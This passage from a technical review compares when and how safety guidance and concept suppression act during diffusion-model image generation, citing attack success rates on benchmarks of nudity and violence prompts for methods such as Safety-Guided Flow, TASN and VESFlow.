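| + Safe Denoiser | 0.354 | 0.526 | 0.481 | 36.6 |
| + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.228 | 0.353 | 0.297 | 36.8 |
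| + Decoupled Safety Control | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.169 | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.3 |
| + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 | 22.6 |
| + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.7 |
| + Decoupled Safety Control | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.167 | 21.0 |

On Ring-A-Bell, Decoupled Safety Control cut the rate from 0.481 to 0.089 with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 0.278 to 0.025 with SAFREE. These rates are based on few images. With one image per prompt, 0.025 is two failures, compared with four for Safety-Guided Flow. The larger MMA-Diffusion test is more convincing. Human annotators who didn't know which method had made each image judged 13% of the images from SAFREE plus Decoupled Safety Control unsafe, compared with 48% of those from SAFREE plus Safety-Guided Flow.

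These results count against a general rule that safety guidance must stop early. Decoupled Safety Control applies its full correction for almost twice as long as Safety-Guided Flow does, and it has lower attack success rates and lower FID. The comparison shows that guidance can continue well past the midpoint without the damage seen in the window tests. It doesn't show that longer guidance is better, because Decoupled Safety Control's corrections are also more selective.

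*Decoupled Safety Control* includes an ablation on MMA-Diffusion that replaces one part of the method at a time with SAFREE's default behaviour. Replacing the part that handles strength and release raised the attack success rate the most, from 0.167 to 0.492. That increase equals three quarters of the method's improvement over SAFREE's 0.601, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing because the replaced part also controls strength. Replacing any of the other four parts raised the rate to between 0.394 and 0.462. The five increases add up to more than three times the whole improvement, so the parts depend on one another and none has a separate share. A test that changed only the 72% starting point for the release would show the effect of timing much more clearly.

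### When a guarantee needs late action

Every method so far makes unsafe images less likely, but none guarantees a safe result. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, do aim for a guarantee. They also start from a function $h$ that is positive for acceptable samples, but add an allowance $A(t)$ that shrinks to zero by the end:

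$$\tilde h(x,t) = h(x) + A(t)$$

Pure noise almost always violates the constraint, so the initial allowance is large enough to cover the violation. If the noise scores $h = -16$ and the allowance shrinks evenly, the sampler tolerates a score of −8 halfway through, −1.6 after 90% of the run and nothing below 0 at the end. At each step it makes the smallest change that satisfies

$$\tilde h_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_{\text{now}}$$

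where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\alpha$ limits how fast $\tilde h$ may fall. If $\tilde h$ starts at or above zero and this condition holds at every step, $\tilde h$ can never become negative. The allowance is zero at the end, so the finished sample satisfies the original constraint. The proof needs the condition to hold all the way to the last step. The working version uses a linear approximation to it, and the experiments produced no violations.

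A constraint that tightens late might seem to need most of its guidance late, but the opposite can happen. In a test on simulated trajectories of a chaotic system, the corrections were largest at the beginning and close to zero after about 40% of the run. Gadginmath and colleagues also show that early corrections are cheaper for samplers that add fresh noise. The bound on how far guidance shifts the distribution of samples is

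$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k \frac{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}{g_k^2}\,\Delta t$$

where $u_k$ is the correction at step $k$ and $g_k$ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. Halving $g_k$ makes the same correction cost four times as much. So both barrier arguments favour acting early where possible. They disagree about the end of the run, where Safety-Guided Flow stops and Gadginmath and colleagues continue to enforce the constraint.

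Their comparison of schedules doesn't help settle the timing, because both schedules tighten early. They describe an allowance proportional to $t^3$ as tightening late, and compare it with an exponential one that tightens early. But $t$ runs from 1 to 0 during sampling, so the cubic allowance has already fallen to 12.5% at the midpoint, lower than the exponential one at 18%.

A more useful experiment switched the control off at different times while guiding a model of bedroom photographs to reproduce a given picture of a window in one part of the image. When control stopped at progress 0.95, the result looked the same as with control throughout. At 0.7, the window lost the thin bars across its glass. At 0.4, only its frame and position remained, and at 0.1 the model generated a headboard instead. The experiment used a single starting noise, but the order in which features disappeared matches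 the evidence on layout and detail from earlier sections.

Late guidance is therefore necessary when the unguided model could still break the constraint. This is true of constraints on exact pixel values, because the last steps change them. Constraints on content can also be broken if the sampler adds fresh noise and guidance stops inside a critical window. In the two-cluster example, if guidance stops with the partial image at the centre of the safe cluster, the chance of an unsafe result is 12% at noising time $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$ and below 0.001% one unit later in generation. The lower figure is not a guarantee, but it may be good enough.

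Görgün and colleagues could often add accessories to a picture almost halfway through generation. A safeguard that stops at progress 0.22 therefore probably leaves plenty of time for a small weapon or hateful symbol to appear if the prompt asks for one. The window tests on nudity can't rule this out, since nudity usually takes up more of the picture.

A guarantee also requires a reliable $h$. When Gadginmath and colleagues used image classifiers for $h$, the classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe, so the control never activated. The guarantee also became inexact in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where control acts on the latent but the constraint applies to the decoded image, and the required window came out blurred and discoloured. For nudity or violence in a latent diffusion model, guidance that lasts until the end can reduce the risk, but this method doesn't guarantee safe output.

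### Why early guidance can work when early negative prompts fail

Ban and colleagues found that negative prompts can backfire when they act only at the start. Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow also act only at the start, yet they make images safer. One reason is that a negative prompt has nothing to cancel until the object begins to form, whereas these two methods steer away from unsafe reference images, which are available from the first step.

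That first push must be imprecise, because the predicted clean image is still a blur. The blur is probably about equally close to many of the reference images, so the sampler moves away from something like their average. This won't remove a pair of glasses from a portrait, but it may prevent an arrangement that the unsafe images share, such as a large unclothed figure in the middle of the frame. The resulting change in composition would spoil an edit but is usually acceptable in a safeguard.

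How long the guidance lasts also matters. In the reverse-activation example, the negative prompt was active for three of 30 steps. Safe Denoiser acts for 11 of 50 steps, and Safety-Guided Flow for 20. The maximum preset of Safe Latent Diffusion uses text from the first step but stays on until the end, so it can later suppress an object that its early steps encouraged. That preset had the lowest rate of inappropriate images of the four.

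In the nudity tests, Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow always ran on top of Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. Those safeguards may have removed content that would otherwise have returned after the early guidance stopped. The test on copied training images used no other safeguard, so it is better evidence that early guidance can work alone. However, copying a whole photograph is a different problem from drawing an unsafe object.

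For a new concept, it is therefore sensible to start reference-based guidance at the first step and find the stopping point by experiment. One can keep the unsafe prompt in place, stop the guidance at a later step in each run, and record when the concept no longer returns. The test should use the intended guidance strength, with any other safeguards switched off at first because they could hide a guidance window that is too short.

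## Suppressing a concept inside the network at chosen steps

Safety guidance lets the network respond to an unsafe prompt and then corrects the prediction. Other methods weaken the concept inside the network, in the cross-attention layers that carry the prompt into the image. Bandara and colleagues ran the most detailed test of timing for this approach, using their method, Timestep-Adaptive Spectral Nullification (TASN). On Stable Diffusion 1.4, suppressing nudity during the first five of 30 steps removed more of it than suppressing it during any later stretch they tried.

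### Splitting cross-attention into components

TASN adds timing to an earlier method, Spectral Nullification. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) developed that method from the observation that an attention head does two separate jobs. Its queries and keys set how much each image position draws on each word. The product of its value and output matrices, $W$, sets what a word adds to the image's features. The attention weights change as the image forms, but $W$ is the same at every step.

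Singular value decomposition splits $W$ into a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component measures how far a text vector points along $u_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ (here a fixed number, not the noise level), and adds that amount of $v_i$ to the image features. To find the components that carry a concept, Bae and colleagues compare two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They average each prompt's text vectors into a single vector $c$ and give component $i$ the score

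$$\left|\sigma_i\,(c_{\text{concept}} - c_{\text{base}})\cdot u_i\right|$$

If $\sigma_i$ is 2 and the projections of the two vectors onto $u_i$ are 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 1.0. The method ranks the components of all heads together and removes the top 20% from $W$. This needs no training, and restoring the components undoes it.

They also tried the opposite of removal, generating images in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with only a concept's components. This gave patterns without a scene for artistic styles, but complete human figures for nudity. The nudity components therefore carry more than nudity, and removing them may also affect harmless pictures of people. Removing the top 15% to 20% of the components was enough to eliminate a concept, while removing more than 30% could spoil the whole image.

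On P4D, a set of adversarial prompts that elicit nudity, Spectral Nullification lowered the attack success rate in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 69.76% to 18.54%. It also made ordinary images match their captions less well. Bandara and colleagues measured a drop in CLIP score from 31.54 to 30.64 on 1,000 everyday captions.

### Measuring a concept's energy at each step

Spectral Nullification removes the same components throughout generation. To find out when those components are active, Bandara and colleagues ran pairs of prompts with and without a concept and recorded the cross-attention output at every step. They averaged the output over all image positions, took the difference between the two prompts, and measured how far it pointed along each $v_i$:

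$$\delta_i(t) = \left|\left(\bar{x}_{\text{concept}}(t) - \bar{x}_{\text{base}}(t)\right)\cdot v_i\right|, \qquad E(t) = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i(t)^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the averaged output, and $E(t)$ is the concept's energy at step $t$. For example, two components of 3 and 4 would give an energy of 5.

They measured 36 concepts, with six pairs of prompts for each. Twelve were kinds of unsafe content (such as nudity, blood and weapons), twelve were objects and twelve styles. The table gives the average steps by which half and 90% of a concept's total energy had accumulated. The noise levels are calculated assuming that the 30 steps are evenly spaced over Stable Diffusion 1.4's usual schedule.

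| Category | Half spent, SD 1.4 | Noise level then | 90% spent, SD 1.4 | Half spent, SDXL | 90% spent, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| Objects | 6.3 | 4.9 | 18.1 | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| Styles | 8.7 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 23.2 |

Both models show the same order, but both are U-Nets. Styles come last here but settle early in prompt-switching experiments. This is partly because energy measures what the prompt still contributes, rather than what an intervention can still change.

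Bandara and colleagues checked whether the decline is specific to the concept or general to cross-attention. They measured how well words align with the active components. "Nude" aligned strongly at first and then faded, while unrelated words such as "algorithm" stayed near zero. But their formula multiplies each word's alignment by $\delta_i(t)$, so any word that aligns at the start must fade as the energy does. The check therefore shows that the components match the concept's meaning, but not that the decline is specific to the concept. The differences between categories are better evidence that it is specific, since a general decline would affect all three alike.

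### Suppression in proportion to energy

Let $s_t$ be the strength of suppression at step $t$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let $e_t$ be the size of the concept's contribution at that step. Bandara and colleagues assume that suppression removes $s_t e_t$ of the concept and does damage of $s_t^2 g^2$, where $g$ is the size of the other information that the same components carry. The task is to remove a total of at least $R$ with as little damage as possible:

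$$\min \sum_t s_t^2\, g^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t s_t e_t \ge R$$

At the best solution, a little more suppression must cost the same per unit of concept removed at every step. The extra damage at step $t$ is $2 s_t g^2$ and the extra removal is $e_t$, so $2 s_t g^2 / e_t$ has to be the same number everywhere. Suppression is therefore proportional to the concept's contribution, and meeting the budget exactly gives

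$$s_t = \frac{R\,e_t}{\sum_k e_k^2}$$

For three steps with energies 4, 2 and 1 and a removal budget of 3.5, the squared energies add up to 21, so the suppression strengths are 3.5 × 4 / 21 = 0.67, then 0.33 and 0.17. Uniform suppression would meet the same budget with a strength of 0.5 at every step. Damage is in units of $g^2$.

| Energy | Proportional: strength | Removed | Damage | Uniform: strength | Removed | Damage |
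|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 0.58 | | 3.5 | 0.75 |

The proportional schedule removes the same amount with 22% less damage. This result depends on damage growing with the square of the strength. If damage grew in direct proportion to strength, the least damaging schedule would suppress completely at the step with the most energy before suppressing at any other.

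The derivation also assumes that $g$ stays constant during generation. Bandara and colleagues found that $g^2$ varied by only about 9% around its average, compared with 67% for the energy. They therefore use the measured energy in place of $e_t$ and set

$$s_t = \left(\frac{E(t)}{\max_k E(k)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 1$ by default, so suppression is complete at the peak and weaker elsewhere. TASN also chooses its components afresh at each step. From the 20% that Spectral Nullification would remove, it suppresses only those with at least a tenth of the strongest component's activity at that step.

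### Suppressing nudity in one window at a time

To test whether timing matters, Bandara and colleagues applied ordinary Spectral Nullification during one part of the run at a time, using the P4D prompts. The table also gives the average reduction in attack success rate per suppressed step.

| Steps suppressed | Attack success rate | Reduction (points) | Reduction per step | CLIP score, ordinary captions | Share of energy |
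|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | – | – | 31.54 | – |
| 0–5 | 37.85% | 31.91 | 6.38 | 31.47 | 43% |
| 5–10 | 57.64% | 12.12 | 2.42 | 31.41 | 23% |
| 10–20 | 63.18% | 6.58 | 0.66 | 31.24 | 22% |
| 20–30 | 67.43% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 31.12 | 12% |
| All | 18.54% | 51.22 | 1.71 | 30.64 | 100% |

Suppression at a step in the first window removed about 27 times as much nudity as at a step in the last, and harmed the match between images and ordinary captions a third as much. But suppressing only the first five steps still left more than a third of the prompts producing nudity, twice as many as suppressing every step. The reductions from the four windows add up to 52.9 points, close to the 51.2 from suppressing every step, so each window seems to contribute separately.

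In Ban and colleagues' example, applying a negative prompt during the first five of 30 steps contributed almost nothing, because there was little to cancel yet. Spectral Nullification, by contrast, can work before anything has formed, because it weakens the prompt's own contribution.

The window test also suggests that energy isn't ideal for setting the schedule. The first five steps had 43% of the energy but gave 62% of the full reduction, while the last ten had 12% and gave less than 5%. Harm to ordinary images rose from 0.014 CLIP points per step in the first window to 0.042 in the last, although the derivation treats damage as constant. Both patterns favour a schedule more concentrated on the early steps than TASN's. But when Bandara and colleagues tried a sharper schedule, with $\gamma = 2$, the attack success rate barely changed (11.14%, compared with 10.93% at $\gamma = 1$) and the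 CLIP score rose only from 31.37 to 31.42. A flatter schedule, with $\gamma = 0.5$, removed slightly more nudity (the attack success rate was 9.88%) but lowered the CLIP score to 31.07.

Nudity also differs from the average for unsafe content, which accumulates 90% of its energy by step 13.6. If nudity's energy is spread evenly within each window, it reaches 50% at about step 6.5, later than the average object, and only 88% by step 20. Unless the two analyses measured energy differently, a schedule based on the category average would stop suppressing nudity too soon.

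### Less suppression, more removal

TASN suppresses some of the same components as Spectral Nullification, and never more strongly. Its total suppression, measured as strength times number of components and summed over all steps, is 19,068, compared with 49,140 for Spectral Nullification. Yet the attack success rate on P4D was lower with TASN, at 10.93% compared with 18.54%.

The derivation explains why TASN should do less damage to images, but not why it should remove more nudity. In the theory, complete suppression at every step removes the most. With energies of 4, 2 and 1, complete suppression removes 7, while TASN's strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 remove 5.25. TASN should therefore produce better images but let more nudity through.

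One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the suppressed components also help to draw clothes. When used alone, they produce whole human figures, so removing all of them at every step might take away information that the model needs to draw a clothed figure.

Part of the gap may come from the measurements. The rates of 69.76% and 18.54% are identical to those Bae and colleagues published, and match 143 and 38 images out of 205. The rates for TASN and the four single windows don't match any whole number of images out of 205. Bandara and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different number of images. Running both methods under the same conditions would show how much of the gap is real.

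They also compared the two methods at nearly equal budgets by limiting Spectral Nullification to the top 8% of components. Spectral Nullification then had an attack success rate of 43.27% and a CLIP score of 31.16, both worse than TASN's. TASN's advantage therefore isn't simply because it suppresses less. But the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the smaller set also leaves out components that TASN can suppress when they are active. Applying TASN's strengths in a shuffled order would isolate timing better.

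Each half of TASN gives most of the improvement on its own. Varying only the strength of suppression lowered the attack success rate to 12.76%, with a CLIP score of 31.25. Varying only the set of components gave 11.71% and 31.19. Using both raised the CLIP score to 31.37, so the components that TASN selects must still carry something useful. This conflicts with the theory that choosing the right components removes all the damage, which would leave no reason to weaken suppression later in the run.

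TASN also outperforms Spectral Nullification on concepts other than nudity. The test used 20 prompts for each of the 36 concepts and used CLIP to detect whether the concept was present. TASN lowered the average attack success rate from 38.5% to 25.6% for unsafe content, from 45.2% to 36.7% for objects and from 54.8% to 41.2% for styles. These rates are still high. The window test covered only nudity, so the choice of steps for objects and styles is based on energy measurements alone.

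*SAeUron* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder instead of singular value decomposition to find what to suppress. The autoencoder's features are easier to interpret, but training it requires storing many activations, and running it slows generation by about 10%. The method can remove some concepts that the autoencoder never saw in training, though less accurately. Spectral Nullification doesn't require training an autoencoder because it works directly on the model's matrices.

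### Fine-tuning at selected steps

Fine-tuning can also target particular steps, but all steps share the edited weights, so training at one noise level can change the model's behavior at another. Methods that train on selected steps therefore often include a separate measure to protect the other steps.

According to Bandara and colleagues, ANT (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to keep its original predictions in the early steps and reverse the direction of classifier-free guidance in the middle and late steps. Given a prompt for the unwanted concept, the model sets up the layout as usual, then steers the image away from the concept. This should preserve the composition, but ANT does not suppress the concept during the steps where suppression worked best in the window test.

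*TRCE* (2025) first edits the cross-attention matrices so that a prompt containing a malicious concept works like a similar prompt with a safe concept. It then fine-tunes the model at an early stage of sampling, before visual details appear, using safe and unsafe predictions from a reference model to steer it.

Other methods choose the steps for each concept. In *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026), Miao, Fang and colleagues argue that each concept depends on a small set of critical steps. They find these steps with a diffusion classifier, which identifies what a noisy image shows by checking which description best helps the model predict the noise. Training then shifts the model's predictions for the unwanted concept towards those for a substitute, while one extra loss term protects the early steps and another protects other concepts. They report lowering FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while still removing the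 concept. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) also fine-tunes only at selected steps, listed in a table, and varies the wording of the training prompts to make the removal more robust.

Bandara and colleagues compared several methods for suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates. Its first column covers K77, one of three versions of the Ring-A-Bell attack.

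| Method | Ring-A-Bell K77 | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 87.4% | 25.0% | 68.1% | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| ANT | 61.4% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| SDErasure | 77.3% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 17.7% | 13.9% |
| Spectral Nullification | 30.5% | 4.2% | 17.6% | 18.5% | 8.5% |
| TASN | 21.0% | 2.3% | 12.2% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 6.3% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 11.7% | 7.0% |

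ANT and SDErasure kept images well matched to ordinary captions but were weak against Ring-A-Bell. SDErasure chooses its steps differently from ANT and did even worse on K77, so ANT's weakness may not be due to its late start. The methods also differ in their training objectives, so the comparison can't show which steps are best for fine-tuning. TASN is not the strongest safeguard, because the strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion let through much less on K77 and about the same on three of the other four benchmarks. However, ordinary images match their captions better with TASN than with that preset.

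### Adding an object class with two kinds of steering

Activation steering can also add an attribute, and this may work best at late steps. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) presents NA-RFM, a method for models that take neither prompts nor class labels. The user specifies a class with example images, and NA-RFM steers the model towards it with a coarse correction at high noise and edits to the network's activations later.

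The coarse correction treats images as a Gaussian cloud. For class $c$, with average image $\mu_c$, it estimates the clean image from a rescaled partial image $x$ as

$$D_c(x) = \mu_c + \sum_j \frac{\nu_j}{\nu_j + \sigma^2}\,\big((x-\mu_c)\cdot p_j\big)\,p_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, the $p_j$ are the directions in which images of the class vary most, and $\nu_j$ is the variance along each. A direction with variance 4 keeps 80% of its signal at a noise level of 1 but only 4% at a noise level of 10. The sampler adds a multiple of $D_c(x) - D_{\text{all}}(x)$ to the predicted clean image, where $D_{\text{all}}$ uses all images instead of one class. At very high noise, this is simply the difference between two average images, much like the first correction in classifier-free guidance.

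For the later edits, Wang and colleagues learn a direction that separates the target class from the rest, then add it to the activations of one block. They learn it from real images with moderate added noise, because heavy noise hides the class. On CIFAR-10, a simple classifier barely beat chance on the activations of very noisy images but exceeded 80% accuracy at low noise. Directions learned at low noise also remained similar at intermediate noise levels, so a single direction can be used at many steps.

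Activations recorded during generation did predict the final class at high noise, as expected with a deterministic sampler. Wang and colleagues could have learned directions for the early steps from generated images, but they would have had to generate and label many images for every new target.

On CIFAR-10, the late edits did most of the work:

| Method | Images in the target class | FID |
|---|---|---|
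| Coarse correction only, weaker | 62% | 99 |
| Coarse correction only, stronger | 80% | 120 |
| Activation edits only, all steps | 94.8% | 40.3 |
| Both | 96.6% | 41.4 |

They then varied the window for the activation edits in a 100-step run, without the coarse correction. The noise levels below follow from the linear schedule they describe.

| Steps edited | Noise level at start | Images in the target class |
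|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 157 | 94.3% |
| First 50 | 157 | 24.2% |
| Last 50 | 3.4 | 90.2% |
| Last 30 | 1.2 | 75.6% |
| Last 20 | 0.7 | 60.8% |
| Last 10 | 0.3 | 35.2% |

By chance, 10% of images would fall in the target class. Early edits probably fail because the direction comes from low-noise activations and doesn't fit the early steps, so their failure is weak evidence that the class can't be changed early. The late results are more informative. Khilar found that the exact class of a CIFAR-10 image usually settles at a noise level of about 1.1, yet edits that began at 0.7 still put most images in the target class, so strong steering can change the class even after it would normally have settled. But these figures come from an image classifier, and very late edits may add enough of a class's texture for the classifier to recognize it without producing a convincing object.

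The choice of block mattered as much as the window. Editing the last block before the U-Net's middle block gave 97.9% accuracy, while editing the middle block itself gave 47.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to leakage through skip connections, which Tinaz and colleagues also suspected. An edit just before the middle block reaches both that block and a skip connection.

NA-RFM also worked on a diffusion transformer, SiT-XL/2. Adding activation edits to the coarse correction raised accuracy on ImageNet classes from 12.9% to 61.3%. Accuracy reached only 14.1% on bird species, most of which the model had never seen in training.

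### Adding a style late

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, leave the early steps almost untouched so that a style doesn't disturb the composition. They freeze Stable Diffusion 1.5 and train a small network to turn the prompt into a short code, typically 16 numbers. The code sets a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for the activations $h$ in the middle and up blocks, and the method adds

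$$\Delta h = a\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma \odot \text{norm}(h) + \beta\big)$$

The gate $f(t)$ follows an S-shaped curve that is low early in the 30-step run and rises towards 1 near the end. The user sets the overall strength $a$. At $a = 0$, the output is identical to the original model's. Training on one style takes about 250 images and 20 minutes.

Wu and Summa compared this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small matrices to a model's weights and acts at every step. They matched the two methods on how similar the styled image stayed to the original, then measured how much closer it moved to the Art Nouveau style, using CLIP for both measurements.

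| Steering strength | Similarity to original, steering / LoRA | Style gain, steering | Style gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 / 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 / 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 / 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

Across four art styles, increasing the steering strength always increased the style gain and reduced the similarity to the original. LoRA's style gain rose at first but fell at high strengths. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference is due to timing, because LoRA also changes weights instead of activations. Removing the gate tests the effect of timing more directly. Wu and Summa report that without the gate, strong steering disrupted the content and no longer increased the style steadily.

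That supports keeping strong style edits out of the early steps, but they didn't compare different starting points for the gate. Their style measure counts any rise in similarity, the same easy standard that Tinaz and colleagues used. They tested only U-Nets and didn't use the method to suppress anything. A late gate might work poorly for suppression, because the prompt could establish the unwanted style before the gate opens. Testing this would require repeating for styles the window experiment that Bandara and colleagues ran for nudity.

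## What happens to timing when there are only a few steps

Few-step models generate an image in about one to eight steps. Developers usually make them by distillation, in which a network learns to do in one step what the original model does in many. The resulting models can lose little quality. In *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026), a model with four steps scored 0.90 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain what the prompt describes, and rivalled the 30-step original. It scored 0.85 with two steps and 0.74 with one.

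### How a window shrinks

A four-step rectified-flow sampler with evenly spaced steps runs the network at $t = 1$, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, where 1 is pure noise. The first step lowers the noise level to 3, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reaches about a third of the way through its run. That step covers most of the period in which Tinaz and colleagues could move objects. With two steps, the first ends at a noise level of 1, so it determines the layout, the objects and much of the style.

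The windows from earlier sections therefore contain fewer steps. Ban and colleagues' window for negative prompts spanned ten steps, but only one of the four steps here, at $t = 0.75$, falls within the same noise levels.

In a four-step sampler, the window of Safety-Guided Flow, from $t = 1$ to 0.8, contains one step, the first. Kim and colleagues' published algorithm corrects every step whose time lies in the window, including the one at $t = 1$. Choi and Yoon state that the window contains no modified step, which is true only if the step at $t = 1$ is left out, yet they count it as a step when they test skipping it. The correction at this step is weak because the sampler then mixes the corrected clean image with noise in the proportions for $t = 0.75$, so only a quarter of the correction reaches the partial image. Choi and Yoon found that guidance confined to this window changed almost nothing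 in their four-step model.

Many safeguards also rely on small corrections adding up. If a method moves the partial image by 0.03 at every step, it moves it by 1.5 over 50 steps but only 0.12 over four. A stronger correction can restore the total, but the sampler still has fewer chances to adjust the correction as the image takes shape. In a four-step run, each correction covers a quarter of the process.

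### Editing the velocity

Choi and Yoon's alternative, VESFlow, tries to give the model the velocity it would have if it generated only safe images. The derivation starts from the rectified-flow velocity, $v = \hat\epsilon - \hat x_0$. The predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ equals $-t\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the density of partial images at time $t$, and the predicted clean image is $(x_t - t\hat\epsilon)/(1-t)$. Substituting both gives

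$$v = -\frac{x_t}{1-t} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$$

Keeping only the images that turn out safe changes nothing here except the density. By Bayes' rule, its logarithm changes by $\log P(\text{safe}\mid x_t)$ plus a constant, so the velocity changes by

$$\Delta v = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla\log P(\text{safe}\mid x_t) \approx \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1-g(\hat x_0)}$$

Here $g$ is a classifier's estimate that the predicted clean image is unsafe. The velocity points from image to noise and the sampler moves against it, so the edit pushes the image towards a lower $g$.

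The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1, so the edit is strongest early without a hand-made schedule. The other factor, $\nabla g/(1-g)$, depends on how unsafe the classifier rates the image. If $g$ comes from a sigmoid, this factor equals $g$ times the gradient of the classifier's raw score. For the same $t$ and raw-score gradient, the edit to an image rated 1% unsafe is one ninetieth as strong as the edit to one rated 90% unsafe.

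The time factor is infinite at $t = 1$, so Choi and Yoon replace its denominator with $1 - \min(t, t_{\max}) + 0.01$. With $t_{\max} = 0.95$, the factors at the four steps are 16.7, 2.9, 0.98 and 0.33, so the first step has 80% of the total weight. With $t_{\max} = 0.99$, the first factor rises to 50.

The infinity comes from VESFlow's approximation. The velocity can also be written as $(x_t - \hat x_0)/t$, so the exact edit is the difference between the overall and the safe predicted clean image, divided by $t$, which is finite at $t = 1$. In the exact formula, $P(\text{safe}\mid x_t)$ depends less and less on $x_t$ as $x_t$ approaches pure noise, so its gradient shrinks and offsets the growing factor. VESFlow instead uses the classifier's gradient at the predicted clean image, which may not shrink. The cap compensates for this, and its value has to be tuned.

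### How well it works with four and eight steps

Choi and Yoon tested VESFlow on FLUX.1-lite with eight steps and on a four-step MeanFlow model distilled from it. A MeanFlow model predicts the average velocity over a whole step instead of the velocity at one moment. They used one nudity detector for guidance and another, NudeNet, to grade the images. Among the other methods in the table, STG adjusts the prompt's vectors during sampling, DVE pushes the velocity towards a substitute concept such as "dressed", and EraseAnything fine-tunes the model. Each cell gives the result for four steps, then eight. The first three columns are attack success rates.

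| Method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | FID, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% / 64.6% | 41.7% / 66.5% | 80.8% / 82.4% | 60.0 / 62.3 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8% / 72.2% | 33.0% / 63.2% | 76.0% / 88.4% | 60.5 / 62.2 |
| STG | 67.1% / 65.8% | 40.3% / 67.5% | 76.0% / 48.8% | 60.1 / 62.3 |
| DVE | 57.0% / 29.1% | 33.1% / 18.5% | 68.8% / 17.6% | 64.3 / 61.2 |
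| EraseAnything | 57.0% / 60.8% | 25.0% / 66.0% | 46.0% / 82.4% | 61.4 / 61.4 |
| VESFlow | 15.2% / 26.6% | 7.5% / 5.2% | 49.6% / 42.8% | 60.0 / 62.1 |

With four steps, VESFlow's 15.2% on Ring-A-Bell is 12 of 79 prompts, and its 7.5% on MMA-Diffusion is 30 of 400. Its results on violence are much less impressive. There it used a classifier that Choi and Yoon trained themselves and settings they tuned for nudity. DVE did better on violence with eight steps, though at that strength it sometimes replaced the whole scene.

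Choi and Yoon let Safety-Guided Flow act at every step, so a vanished window can't explain why it did so badly with four steps. With eight steps it was worse than no safeguard on Ring-A-Bell, and they traced part of this to the fresh noise that its code adds after each correction. A noisier version reached 81.0%. A version without fresh noise got 60.8%, which was no longer worse than no safeguard but showed almost no benefit.

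Choi and Yoon describe VESFlow as editing the velocity instead of correcting the trajectory. This distinction is smaller than it sounds, since changing the velocity also moves the partial image. VESFlow also differs from Safety-Guided Flow in that its first correction is very strong and it takes its direction from a classifier rather than from reference images. Nobody has given Safety-Guided Flow the same time factor as VESFlow and compared the two.

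The ablations change what happens at the first step. These are attack success rates on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts:

| VESFlow's first step | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 26.6% | 58.2% |
| Capped at $t_{\max} = 0.95$ | 15.2% | 36.7% |
| Capped at $t_{\max} = 0.99$ | 6.3% | 26.6% |

In the eight-step model, skipping the first step lost most of the benefit. In the four-step model, intervening in only the last three steps achieved about 80% of the reduction that the 0.95 cap gave. So the first step matters in both models, but the four-step result suggests that a safeguard can work without acting there.

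On harmless prompts, FID barely changed, partly because VESFlow compares each prompt with a list of unsafe words and turns off if the similarity is low. Without this filter, the eight-step model's FID rose from 62.3 to 63.6 at the settings used for nudity, and to 67.5 at three times the strength. When Choi and Yoon skipped the correction at the first step, FID didn't get worse at any strength, so the increase comes from that large correction, which is also responsible for much of the safety effect. The filter also cuts the average time to generate a harmless image from 2.16 seconds to 0.96, almost the same as with no safeguard.

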